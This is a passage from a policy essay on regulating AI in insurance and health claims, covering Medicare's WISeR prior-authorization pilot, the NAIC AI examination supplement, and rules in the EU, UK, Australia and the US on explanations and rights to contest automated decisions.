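Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, has mostly paid for treatment without asking doctors to get permission first. That changed for some services in January 2026, when a pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR) began in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot applies to a short list of services that CMS considers prone to fraud or waste, such as steroid injections in the spine and electrical nerve stimulators. CMS plans to run it until the end of 2031.

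CMS assigned a technology company to each state. A doctor sends the company a request with the patient's records, and the company compares them with Medicare's existing coverage rules. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* sets a goal of "auto-approvals" wherever possible and normally requires a response within three days. A licensed clinician must review every request the company intends to deny. The doctor can resubmit as often as they like and ask to discuss the case with a clinician. A doctor who treats the patient without asking first faces a review before Medicare pays.

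WISeR requires a clinician to confirm each refusal, as supporters of human refusals want, but that clinician works on behalf of a company that is paid for refusals. Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, the supplier earns a share of the savings when a request or claim fails, and nothing when it is approved. CMS starts with the average regional cost of the service, then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for quality. If the service costs $1,000 and the rate is 20%, the supplier earns about $200 before the discount.

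CMS has tried to offset this incentive. It audits decisions, pays only once per patient for each service however many times the doctor resubmits, and withholds or takes back the payment if a later request or an appeal succeeds. That last protection works only if the doctor or patient persists. The penalty for poor quality also looks small. Records obtained by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, show that a low score cuts payments by 5% to 10%, so the $200 in the example would fall to $180 at worst. Medicare's actuary warned that suppliers had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible", according to the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*.

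The public knows these details largely because EFF sued CMS in March 2026, after the agency failed to answer a request under the Freedom of Information Act. EFF wanted the suppliers' contracts, any tests of their software for accuracy and bias, and any audits; the suit doesn't try to stop the pilot. EFF (2026) published about 1,000 pages in September, and CMS released more in October. The records contain a lot about delays and payment but rather little about how the software reaches its recommendations.

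Long waits began almost immediately. On 6 February, CMS told Genzeon, the New Jersey supplier, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* (Hanson, 2026) reports that CMS challenged four of the six suppliers in the first three months. Genzeon accepted responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter, in Arizona, blamed a rushed start and said its problems had not affected clinical review. In Washington, 16 hospitals surveyed in April said that approval alone now took four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two.

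A rule about who may refuse a request doesn't help a patient whose request nobody has answered. In Ohio, the supplier Innovaccer warned CMS before the launch that its software was unfinished and said it would approve every request automatically until the system worked. This is how a rule against automatic refusals should handle a breakdown, since the patient gets the benefit of the doubt. Yet Ohio doctors still complained in March that patients were in pain, and one described waiting more than six weeks for the tracking number that comes with a decision.

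Requiring a clinician to review every refusal doesn't keep refusals rare. WISeR has this requirement, yet EFF found that two of its suppliers turned down more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *Big Insurance, Big Tech, and the Hidden Use of AI* reports that one of them, Virtix Health in Washington, approved only 47% of requests. In Texas, the supplier Cohere Health says it uses its technology only to automate approvals, never to deny care. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* reports that officials estimated 62% of requests there succeeded at the first attempt. Medicare Advantage plans approve about 92%, though the comparison is somewhat unfair because CMS chose the WISeR services for being prone to waste.

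The best evidence on the pilot's overall effect is a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, published in the medical journal JAMA in October. They compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the other targeted services by 19.5% in the first six months. Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The study can't separate the effect of the software from the effect of requiring permission, which was new for most of these services.

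EFF itself now argues that "having a human in the loop is probably not enough", according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*. The Center for Health & Democracy, a patient advocacy group, wants to end WISeR and prohibit AI from making any decision that alters care. That prohibition would go further than the laws that forbid only automated refusals.

Congress could end the pilot sooner. In May, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that CMS should have submitted WISeR to Congress before starting it. In June, a House committee approved a spending bill that would ban funding for the pilot, but the bill stalled. In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. Opponents will have another chance when the temporary law that now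 funds the government expires on 11 December.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

The federal government could in principle override state laws on refusals. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. The order also cut states with "onerous" AI laws off from some broadband funds. Cassel argued that the order could not block her bill, because the federal McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 leaves insurance regulation to the states. Congress can override that arrangement, but generally only with a law that specifically concerns insurance.

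Congress has not overridden state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. Since then, the White House has published a framework for a national standard, and the Federal Trade Commission has proposed a policy statement under which some state AI laws would give way to federal regulation. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these measures is a statute. Pressure may have some effect even without a statute, since Colorado replaced its broad AI law in May while the Justice Department and the AI company xAI were suing over it.

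The leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would largely leave alone state laws that require a human decision. It would limit what states can demand of the companies that develop the largest AI models, but preserve state rules for businesses that use AI, which would include insurers. In November Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, proposed a revision that would also let states keep stricter rules on developers than the federal ones. The technology industry still wants one national standard, and its main spokesman argued for it again at a debate on 1 December (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). But Democrats take control of both chambers in January, which makes a broad override of state laws less likely.

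Older federal law already limits these statutes far more. States generally can't apply their insurance laws to employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves, and more than half of Americans with health coverage through a job are in such plans. States also can't set coverage rules for Medicare Advantage. A plan that isn't bound by SB 1120 can therefore refuse a California patient's surgery, even when the company handling the request also handles requests for plans that are.

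## The view that the system itself must be tested and supervised

A doctor who reviews a refusal sees one patient's file and may not be able to tell from it that the software behind the refusal has made the same mistake in thousands of others. Some academics and regulators therefore distrust case-by-case review as the main safeguard. They want firms to test their software before using it and to keep checking the results afterwards, and they want a regulator to make sure firms do both.

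Suppose a motor insurer receives 10,000 claims from each of two cities, and about 100 claims in each city are fraudulent. Its model refers 300 claims to investigators in the first city and 900 in the second. Each of those 900 files contains something that could justify investigation, such as a new policy or a missing receipt, so an investigator who opens one has no reason to object to the referral. Only someone who counts the referrals from each city will notice that three times as many people are waiting in the second, although fraud is no more common there.

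People make systematic mistakes too, but one adjuster's bad habit affects only that adjuster's files, while a model repeats its error in every claim it scores. The study of noise in insurance also supports this view, because reviewing files one at a time would not have revealed how much the underwriters disagreed.

The weakness of this approach is that testing can reveal a pattern of errors without identifying the people harmed. The insurer in the example may learn that it referred hundreds of people in the second city without good reason, but not which ones. Even if the insurer then fixes the model, a claimant who lost three weeks to a needless investigation still needs some way to complain.

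### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies that rely on people to oversee software used by public bodies. Some ban fully automated decisions, some stress that staff may depart from the software's advice, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that the evidence gives little reason to think people can do what any of these policies expect.

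If he is right, the rule can do harm as well as fail. An agency that wants to use a tool with known faults can answer critics by promising that a person will make the final decision. That promise settles the argument and the agency buys the tool, but the person can't reliably catch its errors. When something goes wrong, the blame tends to fall on the employee who approved the result rather than on the people who chose and built the tool.

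Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm for a decision, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that people can oversee it in the way the agency proposes. The public could then review the justification and reject it.

WISeR, the Medicare pilot, fits part of this account, because CMS could point to clinicians' review of every denial while publishing little about how the software works. But Green wrote about government, where voters have some claim to approve what agencies do. They have no such claim over an insurer's fraud model, so a regulator would have to take their place. His test could also protect bad practice. If an insurer must prove that oversight works before it introduces software, but need not prove anything about its existing staff, claimants may be left with adjusters who disagree widely about identical claims.

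### The Stanford proposals

Mello and colleagues raise a similar concern about health insurers but reach a more moderate conclusion. They call the human reviewer "toothless" in many insurers' processes, partly because software often assembles the evidence and writes the summary, which can suggest the "right" answer before the reviewer looks at anything else. They also cite concerns that insurers press reviewers to follow the software's recommendations closely to cut costs. Claims staff often lack clinical training and work under severe time pressure, so they may miss invented or mistaken statements in a summary. If the software learns from the outputs staff accept, those missed errors can make it worse.

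They make five recommendations. The first is that insurers and hospitals vet AI tools before adopting them and monitor them in use, with the most scrutiny for any tool that could wrongly mark a request as not approvable. The second is that monitoring cover bias as well as speed and approval rates, and check whether the training data resemble the insurer's patients and whether the supplier updates the model when coverage policies change. Others include training staff in the tools' common errors and requiring insurers to report which tools they used, how they used them and what resulted.

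The remaining recommendation would change claims work most. Insurers would have to attest that they use AI only to approve straightforward requests, and that a medical professional assesses complex ones without an AI-generated summary or recommendation to deny. For complex health requests, this would rule out the summary-based review that Allianz uses for spoiled-food claims. Mello and colleagues accept that insurers would save less time. That seems reasonable when surgery is at stake, though a reviewer who has to find one relevant page among 600 may also miss it.

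Mello and colleagues doubt that insurers are ready to test and supervise their AI systems. A significant share of insurers don't document how accurate their models are or test them for bias. One large insurer has adopted about 1,000 AI tools, a number that Mello and colleagues say makes meaningful oversight unrealistic. That may be too strong. If a proper check of each tool took one analyst two weeks a year, 1,000 tools would need a team of roughly 45 people. A large insurer could afford that, and could start with the tools that affect claims.

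### The NAIC bulletin and the examination tool

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) adopted its model bulletin on AI in December 2023. The bulletin is a template for guidance that each state's insurance regulator can issue, and it interprets existing law on matters such as unfair claims settlement. Under the bulletin, an insurer should have a written programme that sets out who is responsible for its AI, how it tests and monitors its systems, and how it checks systems bought from suppliers. Regulators can ask to see the programme and the records behind it.

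About 24 states had adopted the bulletin by March 2026, according to Mondaq's *NAIC Intensifies AI Regulatory Focus*. Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* still put the figure at roughly half the states after the summer. Insurers in other states must obey state claims laws whatever software they use, but their regulators haven't told them what an AI programme should contain.

NAIC has been developing a set of questions for examiners to find out whether insurers do what the bulletin describes. The set was first called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool and is now the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. State regulators can use it when they examine how an insurer treats customers or whether its finances are sound. Its four parts, Exhibits A to D, are all optional for the regulator. NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026) contains the full text of version 5.0, published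 at the end of August.

In Exhibit A, the insurer reports how many AI systems it uses in each part of its business, how many it introduced recently, and how many of its models directly affect consumers or its finances. The claims category explicitly includes triage, fast-tracking, the assignment of claims to staff and fraud detection. Regulators can also request an inventory of models in which the insurer rates each model's risk before taking controls into account.

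Much depends on whether a system has a "direct consumer impact". In version 5.0, the term covers systems that advise on or automate decisions and could produce final outcomes such as a denial or a settlement. It applies less to internal tools that don't materially affect an outcome for a particular consumer. An insurer could argue that software that only puts the warehouse worker's claim in a slower queue is such a tool. The regulator would reply that four months without income is a material effect.

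In Exhibit B, the insurer describes its AI programme in prose or by completing a checklist. The questions cover the board's role, testing, suppliers, and whether the insurer tracks complaints caused by AI. For systems that directly affect consumers, an insurer using the prose version also explains whether a person is involved, how it finds errors, and whether it cut staff when it introduced the system. The staffing question is useful because, if an insurer halved its claims team after buying a model, an examiner can ask how the remaining staff have time to review its recommendations.

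Exhibit C covers individual high-risk models, though the insurer sets the criteria for "high risk". For each model, the insurer gives the purpose, developer, limitations and last test date, explains how it tests for accuracy and unfair discrimination, and lists any regulatory action over the model's use. The insurer must also state whether the model automates a decision, suggests one, or only supports staff with information. An insurer could count a fraud score of 85 with no recommended action as support, even though the score determines whether an investigator opens the file.

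Exhibit D lists two dozen types of data, including aerial photographs, social media, voice analysis, income and medical records. The insurer states which ones its models use and who supplied them. The life insurers' group ACLI wanted regulators to drop the exhibit, or at least restrict it to high-risk systems.

### The pilot and the autumn revisions

NAIC's AI evaluation pilot began in March 2026 and was due to run through September in 12 states, including California and Florida, according to its *Meeting Summary Report* (2026). Mondaq gives January as the start, but NAIC's own date is probably more reliable. Hilton reported in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that ten insurers were set to take part and that trade groups had heavily criticised the project. Some states used the pilot's questions in examinations they had already planned, and others sent them as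 a separate questionnaire.

NAIC then revised the text twice. Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026) reports that NAIC received more than 20 comment letters on version 6.0, and that the working group planned to put version 7.0 forward for adoption at NAIC's meeting of 14 to 17 November. The article, dated 18 November, still described version 7.0 as a draft.

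The new version is stricter about human review. Examiners should consider whether the reviewer has real authority to reverse a decision, whether overrides happen and the insurer records them, and whether the reviewer has the experience to judge the tool. They can also look at override rates, and an insurer whose reviewers had rejected none of 50,000 recommendations would need to explain why. New questions cover whether the people who validate a model are independent of those who developed it, and which changes to a model trigger a new review.

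In other respects insurers got much of what they wanted. Exhibit D now covers only high-risk models, and Exhibit C no longer includes a question on testing for proxies, which are neutral-looking data, such as a postcode, that stand in for something like race. But insurers lost an argument over the definition of "adverse consumer impact". An impact can count as adverse without breaking a regulatory standard, so examiners could include a lawful but damaging delay.

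The most doubtful change now lets regulators leave generalised linear models, rule-based systems and fixed formulas out of the inquiry altogether, because state reviews of insurers' rates already cover them. That makes sense for pricing, but a rate filing sets out what an insurer charges and wouldn't normally include its rules for routing or refusing claims. A state that used this option in full would not ask about a system like Cigna's PxDx.

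ACLI had supported such an exclusion by citing EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor. As ACLI read it, EIOPA concluded that the risks of these models come mainly from governance and business practices rather than from their structure. That conclusion better supports the opposite policy, because if the danger lies in how an insurer uses a model, the model's simplicity is no reason to stop examining that use.

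Besides the pilot, California is using a survey on the responsible use of AI in insurance and a public workshop on 15 December to inform future policy, according to NewsBreak's *California Insurance Commissioner Lara Launches Statewide Effort to Establish Consumer Safeguards*.

### What the EU AI Act leaves out

The EU's AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for uses it lists as high-risk. Companies that develop such systems must manage risks, control the quality of data, keep logs and design the system so that people can oversee it. Firms that use the systems have duties of their own. The only insurance uses on the list are risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health cover. Claims handling isn't included, so a model that sends a death claim on a life policy to an investigator is not high-risk.

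The line is odd in disability cases too. The Act lists software that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits, so software that helps to stop a state disability benefit can count as high-risk, but software that does the same job for a private disability insurer is not on the list.

A different entry in the Act covers lenders' systems for evaluating a person's creditworthiness, except those used to detect fraud. The Act doesn't mention hardship applications. A model that estimates whether a borrower could keep up reduced repayments might count as evaluating creditworthiness, but one that only sets the order in which struggling borrowers are called probably wouldn't.

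The EU's "digital omnibus" amendments postpone these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses on this list.

EIOPA's *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management*, published in August 2025, deals with much of what the Act leaves out, including claims. It creates no new duties, but explains to national supervisors how to apply existing insurance law to AI that is neither banned nor high-risk under the Act. An insurer should first assess how much harm a system could do, then choose proportionate controls for fairness, data, record-keeping, explanation, human oversight, accuracy and security. The opinion covers claims triage more clearly than the Act does, but an insurer that ignores it breaks the law only if it also breaks one of the existing rules it is based on.

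### Supervision in Australia and Canada

ASIC's *Beware the gap* found that governance already lagged behind AI use at two of 23 firms. ASIC was also worried about the rest, because most planned to use more AI. Nearly half of the firms had no policy that considered fairness or bias towards consumers, and policies on telling consumers about AI were even less common. A firm can't find skewed patterns in its referrals unless someone there is responsible for looking for them.

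ASIC and the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers, both issued further statements on AI in 2026, but the binding duties still come mostly from general standards. APRA's standard on operational risk, CPS 230, has applied since July 2025 and treats claims processing as one of an insurer's critical operations. The insurer must limit how long a disruption can last and manage any company that handles claims for it as an important supplier.

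This is useful if a claims system crashes after a cyclone, but less useful if the system runs normally and sends the wrong people to investigators, because nothing has been disrupted. For banks, the operations listed in the standard include payments and deposits but not hardship applications.

Canada has gone further in supervising models themselves. Guideline E-23, from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, takes effect on 1 May 2027 and applies to federally regulated banks and insurers. They must keep an inventory of their models, rate the risk of each, have it reviewed before use, monitor it, and retire it properly. The guideline covers AI, older statistical methods, and models from outside suppliers, so an insurer it applies to couldn't leave out a fraud score because it uses a simple formula. But the superintendent's job is to keep institutions sound, while provincial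 regulators oversee how insurers treat their customers. A triage model could delay a few hundred disability claims without threatening the insurer's finances.

### Whether supervisors act on what they find

The objection to this is that firms can produce documents without improving anything. An insurer can have a board policy, an inventory and a completed checklist while its fraud model still refers three times as many people in one city as in the other.

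Some of the best support for the objection comes from people who want more supervision. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best told the NAIC working group in August that two companies can have the same policy but very different governance in practice. Insurers most consistently tell him that a human is in the loop. When Iowa's commissioner, Doug Ommen, asked whether this appeared in written procedures, Imsirovic replied that it mostly came up in conversation and that he had not seen much documentation.

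He also said that better evidence would show that the insurer changed a threshold, restricted the model's use or added human review when monitoring found that the model had become less accurate. It would also include a case in which a person changed the result or stopped the process. By this standard, a monitoring dashboard that has never led to a change is weak evidence, as is a policy that mentions human oversight when no override has been recorded.

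Even accurate documents can go out of date while the model stays the same. Imsirovic cited tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which models given ten times as much computing effort did 59% better at multi-step cyberattacks, with no retraining. The tests did not involve claims, but they are relevant to what a supervisor should approve. If an insurer kept the same language model but allowed it to issue payments, a review of the original version would no longer describe what the system can do.

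Version 7.0 partly meets the objection, since examiners are to request supporting documents along with answers to their questions. But it doesn't set a standard of proof. The working group rejected the formal evidence frameworks that several commenters had proposed and left each regulator to decide, using existing handbooks, when an insurer's word is enough. Mondaq's *NAIC Summer Meeting Sharpens Focus On AI, Data, And Technology Governance* advises insurers to be ready to show how their controls operate in practice, which suggests that their lawyers, at least, expect some checking.

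There is little public evidence that such reviews lead to action. The pilot has changed the questionnaire, but NAIC's August accounts of it mention no insurer that withdrew a model, compensated claimants or paid a penalty as a result. This doesn't prove that nothing happened, because insurers' answers are confidential and examinations can take a long time. ASIC's review ended in a published warning rather than penalties.

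However, poor testing can lead to enforcement. In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender, over allegations that included a failure to test its AI lending model for unfair effects on Black and Hispanic applicants. Earnest agreed to introduce written governance and testing. The case concerned decisions to grant loans, not relief for existing borrowers, and it came from a law enforcement office rather than a supervisor's routine review.

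WISeR is a more encouraging example of supervision. When CMS challenged its suppliers over delays, it did not have to depend on governance documents, because it could count the unanswered requests and the days they had waited. Needless fraud referrals are harder to detect, so regulators would have to require insurers to report how many claims each tool referred, how long those claimants waited and how many of the claims the insurer then paid in full. Mello and colleagues want health insurers to disclose this kind of result to regulators and researchers. The NAIC questions would give examiners some of this information in confidence, but claimants and researchers would still be unable to compare insurers.

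## The view that applicants need rights to know and contest

Even if an examiner discovers that an insurer's model ends disability claims too early, a warehouse worker whose benefits stopped may never hear about it. Supporters of the fourth view start with the worker, because claimants often know facts the software lacks. Perhaps her surgeon operated again in the sixth week, but the software's eight-week recovery forecast ran from the first operation. She could correct that in one phone call if she knew about the forecast and its start date, and if someone at the insurer had to listen.

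Supporters of this view want applicants to be told that software played a part, given reasons for the result, and offered a route to a fresh decision. Data protection authorities make a similar case. *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), calls understanding a decision "fundamental" to choosing whether to contest it. The public seems to agree. *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1)* (2026), an issues paper from Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC, reports that 89% of Australians think they should have a right to know when an automated decision that could affect them uses their personal information.

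### Notice and reasons

An insurer can give notice with just one line in a privacy policy saying that it uses computer programs to help assess claims. The worker would learn far more from a letter stating that on 3 March a program compared her absence with those of past claimants and sent her claim to an examiner. Florida's failed bill would have required a statement in refusal letters, but claimants would have learned almost nothing from it about what the software contributed.

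Insurers already commonly give a reason for refusing a claim, such as that the worker no longer meets the policy's definition of disability. That reason comes from the policy and doesn't reveal the software's forecast. Supporters also want an explanation of why the software produced its result.

For decisions that software makes alone, the ICO wants firms to explain which factors contributed, whether they profiled the person, and whether another organisation's data influenced the outcome. Someone refused a loan might need to know what data the system used, what period it covered and which risk factors it identified. The explanation has to be about that person's case, so a firm can't just repeat its privacy notice. When the firm gives people the result, it should also tell them how to challenge the decision.

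### What the Dun & Bradstreet judgment requires

The leading European ruling on explanations concerns an Austrian mobile operator that refused a customer a €10-a-month phone contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The customer, called CK in the court papers, asked for the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to in such decisions.

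The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) describes a woman who was refused a contract costing €10 a month because an assessment found that she couldn't be relied on to pay. The company that assessed her gave her a score suggesting that her credit was very good, and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. A court in Vienna appointed an expert, who thought she needed the data used, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

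The Court of Justice instead held that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. A firm can't comply by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, and it can't refuse on the grounds that the system is too complicated to explain. CK must be able to understand which of her data the company used, and the company must explain why the score it gave her differed from the real assessment.

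The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell someone how much a change in their data would have changed the result. The warehouse worker, for example, might be told that the program would not have referred her claim if her recovery had started five weeks later. She would see at once that the program had not taken her second operation into account. But a model that uses 40 factors can produce many true statements of this kind. If the insurer told her only that a claimant of 34 would not have been referred, the explanation would be accurate, but she could use it only to argue age discrimination. The judgment leaves national courts to decide whether a particular explanation is good enough.

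Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrets excused it from telling CK more. Under the ruling, a company that makes this argument must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides how much the applicant may see. The Court also held that EU law does not permit an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

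This is a sensible answer to supplier secrecy, because someone other than the supplier decides what has to stay secret. But it is too slow for a disabled worker without wages. An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019. More than five years later, the Court of Justice was still explaining what that ruling entitled her to, and the case then had to go back to Vienna.

### Access to the data and a fresh decision

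The older right to see one's own data may be more useful in triage. In the EU and the UK it applies whether or not software made the decision, so a claimant whom a model only flagged can still ask to see the flag. The Court of Justice treated CK's credit profile as data she could request, even though the company had generated it. A copy of the forecast and the surgery date it relied on would probably show the worker the error, even without an explanation of how the model worked.

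Australian privacy law also gives people access to their data, but a large exception lets organisations withhold evaluative information they generated in a commercially sensitive decision-making process. This exception probably covers fraud scores. The OAIC notes that the General Insurance Code of Practice, an industry code, separately gives customers access to information an insurer relied on in handling their claim. However, disability income cover usually comes from life insurers, which have their own code.

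A claimant who finds an error then needs someone with the power to correct it, which UK law calls human intervention. Under the ICO's draft, the reviewer should be able to change the result, see all the data the system used, and consider any new evidence from the claimant. The claimant must be able to request the review, so occasional spot checks don't count. The ICO also advises firms to track the results of reviews, since frequent changes to decisions may indicate a fault in the system. Tracking would give the insurer some of the information that supporters of system testing want, but only about people who complained.

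The firm has one month to respond and can take two more if the request is complex. The right itself does not require benefits to continue in the meantime. A worker whose benefits are £1,500 a month could be £4,500 short before she got an answer, even if the insurer later paid it all.

### The UK's change of approach

Until 2026, UK law prohibited firms from making significant decisions about people by software alone unless the decision was necessary for a contract, the law authorised it, or the person explicitly consented. The government's summary of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* calls the new rules "a more permissive framework". According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, they took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions.

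A firm can now automate most significant decisions if it provides four safeguards. The amended UK text of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the UK GDPR, lists them as information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention, and a way to contest the result. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* quotes the regulator describing the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

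Public Law Project, a legal charity, told the parliamentary committee that the bill "removes the current right not to have computers make significant decisions about our lives", though it acknowledged an exception for sensitive data. Its objection is a good one, because firms used to have to justify automating a decision, and now the person refused has to contest it. The change may affect insurers and lenders less than other businesses, since under the old rules they could often argue that automation was necessary for a contract.

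The exception is important for disability claims because they depend on health data. An insurer can't use software alone to end a disability claim unless the claimant has explicitly consented to the use of all the data involved, or two other conditions are both met. The decision must be necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law, and there must be a substantial public interest recognised in law. UK law recognises such an interest for insurance, including claims handling. The same restriction could apply to a bank that automatically rejects a hardship application from a borrower who has explained that cancer stopped them working. The bank has more freedom if the borrower mentions only a lost job.

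Firms must also handle data protection complaints under new statutory rules that began on 19 June, according to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*. Ministers can make further regulations on the safeguards and on how much human involvement exempts a decision from them, so these rights could be expanded or reduced without another Act.

### Australia's disclosure duty

Australia has chosen a much weaker rule. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by its Privacy Act must disclose in their privacy policies that they use computer programs to make significant decisions about people, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making them. They must also list the kinds of personal information the programs use and the kinds of decisions involved. Legal 500's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (2026) notes that organisations that fail to comply can face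 civil penalties.

The duty applies to far more software than the UK safeguards do. Piper Alderman's *When The Machine Decides* (2026) explains that under the regulator's final guidance, human review of the output doesn't by itself exempt a firm from disclosure. Spreadsheets and fixed rules are covered as well as AI. Holding Redlich's *OAIC Guidance And How Private Sector Organisations Can Prepare* (2026) lists claims assessment and fraud detection among the uses that may be covered, and Carroll & O'Dea's *Is Software Helping Make Decisions About Your Customers Or Staff?* (2026) mentions credit applications and insurance eligibility.

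But the duty gives an individual claimant very little. The OAIC states that the duty creates no right to contest a decision or request information, and no obligation to notify anyone. The worker could read that her insurer uses health information and software to help assess claims, but every other policyholder would read the same sentence, whether or not a program had flagged their claim.

Western Australia has stronger rules for its own public sector. Since July, bodies covered by the state's privacy law have had to notify people of significant automated decisions, explain on request how they use the software, and let people ask for human intervention. Someone in Perth can therefore have better rights against a state agency than against the private insurer that pays their disability income.

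General insurers still thought the national duty might go too far. In the Insurance Council of Australia's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1)* (2026), they asked the regulator to exclude advisory outputs that a person reviews before making the final decision. That exclusion would have left much claims triage software undisclosed, and the final guidance didn't adopt it as a general rule. Insurers also wanted to describe purposes, such as supporting claims assessment, without naming particular systems. This request is reasonable, because a product name would mean nothing to most claimants.

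The insurers' best point was about the length of privacy policies. They cited a 2026 survey in which 69% of Australians said they always or often agreed to privacy policies without reading most of them. Together with the 89% who want to know about automated decisions, this suggests that people care about the information but that a privacy policy is a poor place for it. A sentence in the refusal letter would be shorter and much more likely to reach the applicant.

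### Complaints to an ombudsman

Data protection rights can get the worker an explanation, but they don't normally get her benefits restored. An outside complaint scheme is usually more useful for that. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service and the Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA) are free to consumers, and their decisions bind the firm if the consumer accepts them. Consumers generally have to give the firm time to put things right first, up to eight weeks in the UK and normally up to 30 days in Australia.

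The UK ombudsman decides what is fair and reasonable in all the circumstances, taking account of the law, regulators' rules and good industry practice. When an insurer stops paying a disability claim it had accepted, the ombudsman generally expects the insurer to show that the claimant no longer meets the policy's definition. A model's forecast that most people recover in eight weeks would be weak evidence against a surgeon's letter about the individual claimant, so the claimant could win without anyone finding out how the model works.

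That helps someone who needs money quickly, and it supports the argument that existing duties can correct a wrong result whatever tool caused it. The ombudsman can tell the insurer to pay the worker, usually with interest, and to compensate her for distress. But it doesn't regulate firms, so it can't fine the insurer or order it to withdraw the model. The ICO can enforce data protection law but can't award her compensation.

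If a complaint suggests that a problem affects other customers, AFCA can investigate it as a systemic issue, press the firm to fix it for everyone, and report serious cases to ASIC. A claimant who notices that a program counted from the wrong operation could therefore help people who never complained.

Borrowers get useful protection too. An Australian lender that rejects a hardship notice must give its reasons and AFCA's contact details in writing. While AFCA considers a complaint, the lender generally can't start or continue court action to recover the debt, and AFCA can change the repayments if it finds for the borrower. These rules don't require the lender to mention software. A borrower told that the proposed repayments were unaffordable might not discover that a program had counted the same credit card twice unless AFCA asked for the calculation.

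### One stopped benefit in four legal systems

Suppose a program uses the wrong surgery date to forecast the worker's recovery and refers her claim to an examiner, who reads the program's summary and ends her benefits. What the worker can find out depends heavily on where she lives.

| Place | Would anyone tell her about the software? | What could she obtain? | Who could decide again? |
|---|---|---|---|
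| EU | Yes, if the law treats the decision as automated | Her data in any case, and an explanation if the decision counts as automated | A person at the insurer if it counts as automated, otherwise its complaints staff or a court |
| UK | Yes, if no person was meaningfully involved | Her data in any case, and specific reasons if software decided alone | A person at the insurer, then the ombudsman |
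| Australia | Only in general terms, in the privacy policy | Her data, unless an exception applies | The insurer's complaints staff, then AFCA |
| US, cover through a private employer | Not under any general federal rule | The claim file and the reasons for the refusal | A different reviewer, then a court |

In the EU and the UK, the insurer would probably argue that the examiner made the decision, so the special rights for automated decisions don't apply. If the insurer is right, the worker loses the right to an explanation and to human intervention. She can still request her data, which should include the forecast and surgery date. UK courts may consider the Dun & Bradstreet judgment but don't have to follow it, because it came after Brexit.

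In Australia, she could request her file, but the insurer might withhold the forecast as a commercially sensitive evaluation. It would find it harder to justify withholding the surgery date, which is a fact about her.

The United States has no general federal right to an explanation of automated decisions, but older rules for employers' benefit plans still give the worker substantial rights to information. The insurer must state specific reasons for its decision, explain why it disagreed with her doctors, and provide any internal criteria it relied on or state that there were none. She can also obtain, free of charge, the documents and other information that the insurer considered or generated while deciding, even if it didn't rely on them. This would seem to include a forecast created for her claim, although an insurer might dispute this if the forecast was stored only on a supplier's system.

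She has 180 days to appeal. The new reviewer can't be the person who ended her benefits or that person's subordinate, and must not defer to the first decision. These rules come closer to guaranteeing a fresh decision than many rules written for AI do. But nobody has to tell her that the file contains a forecast, so she may need a lawyer who knows what to ask for. American workers who bought their own policies don't get these federal rights and depend mostly on state law.

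### Fraud and low take-up

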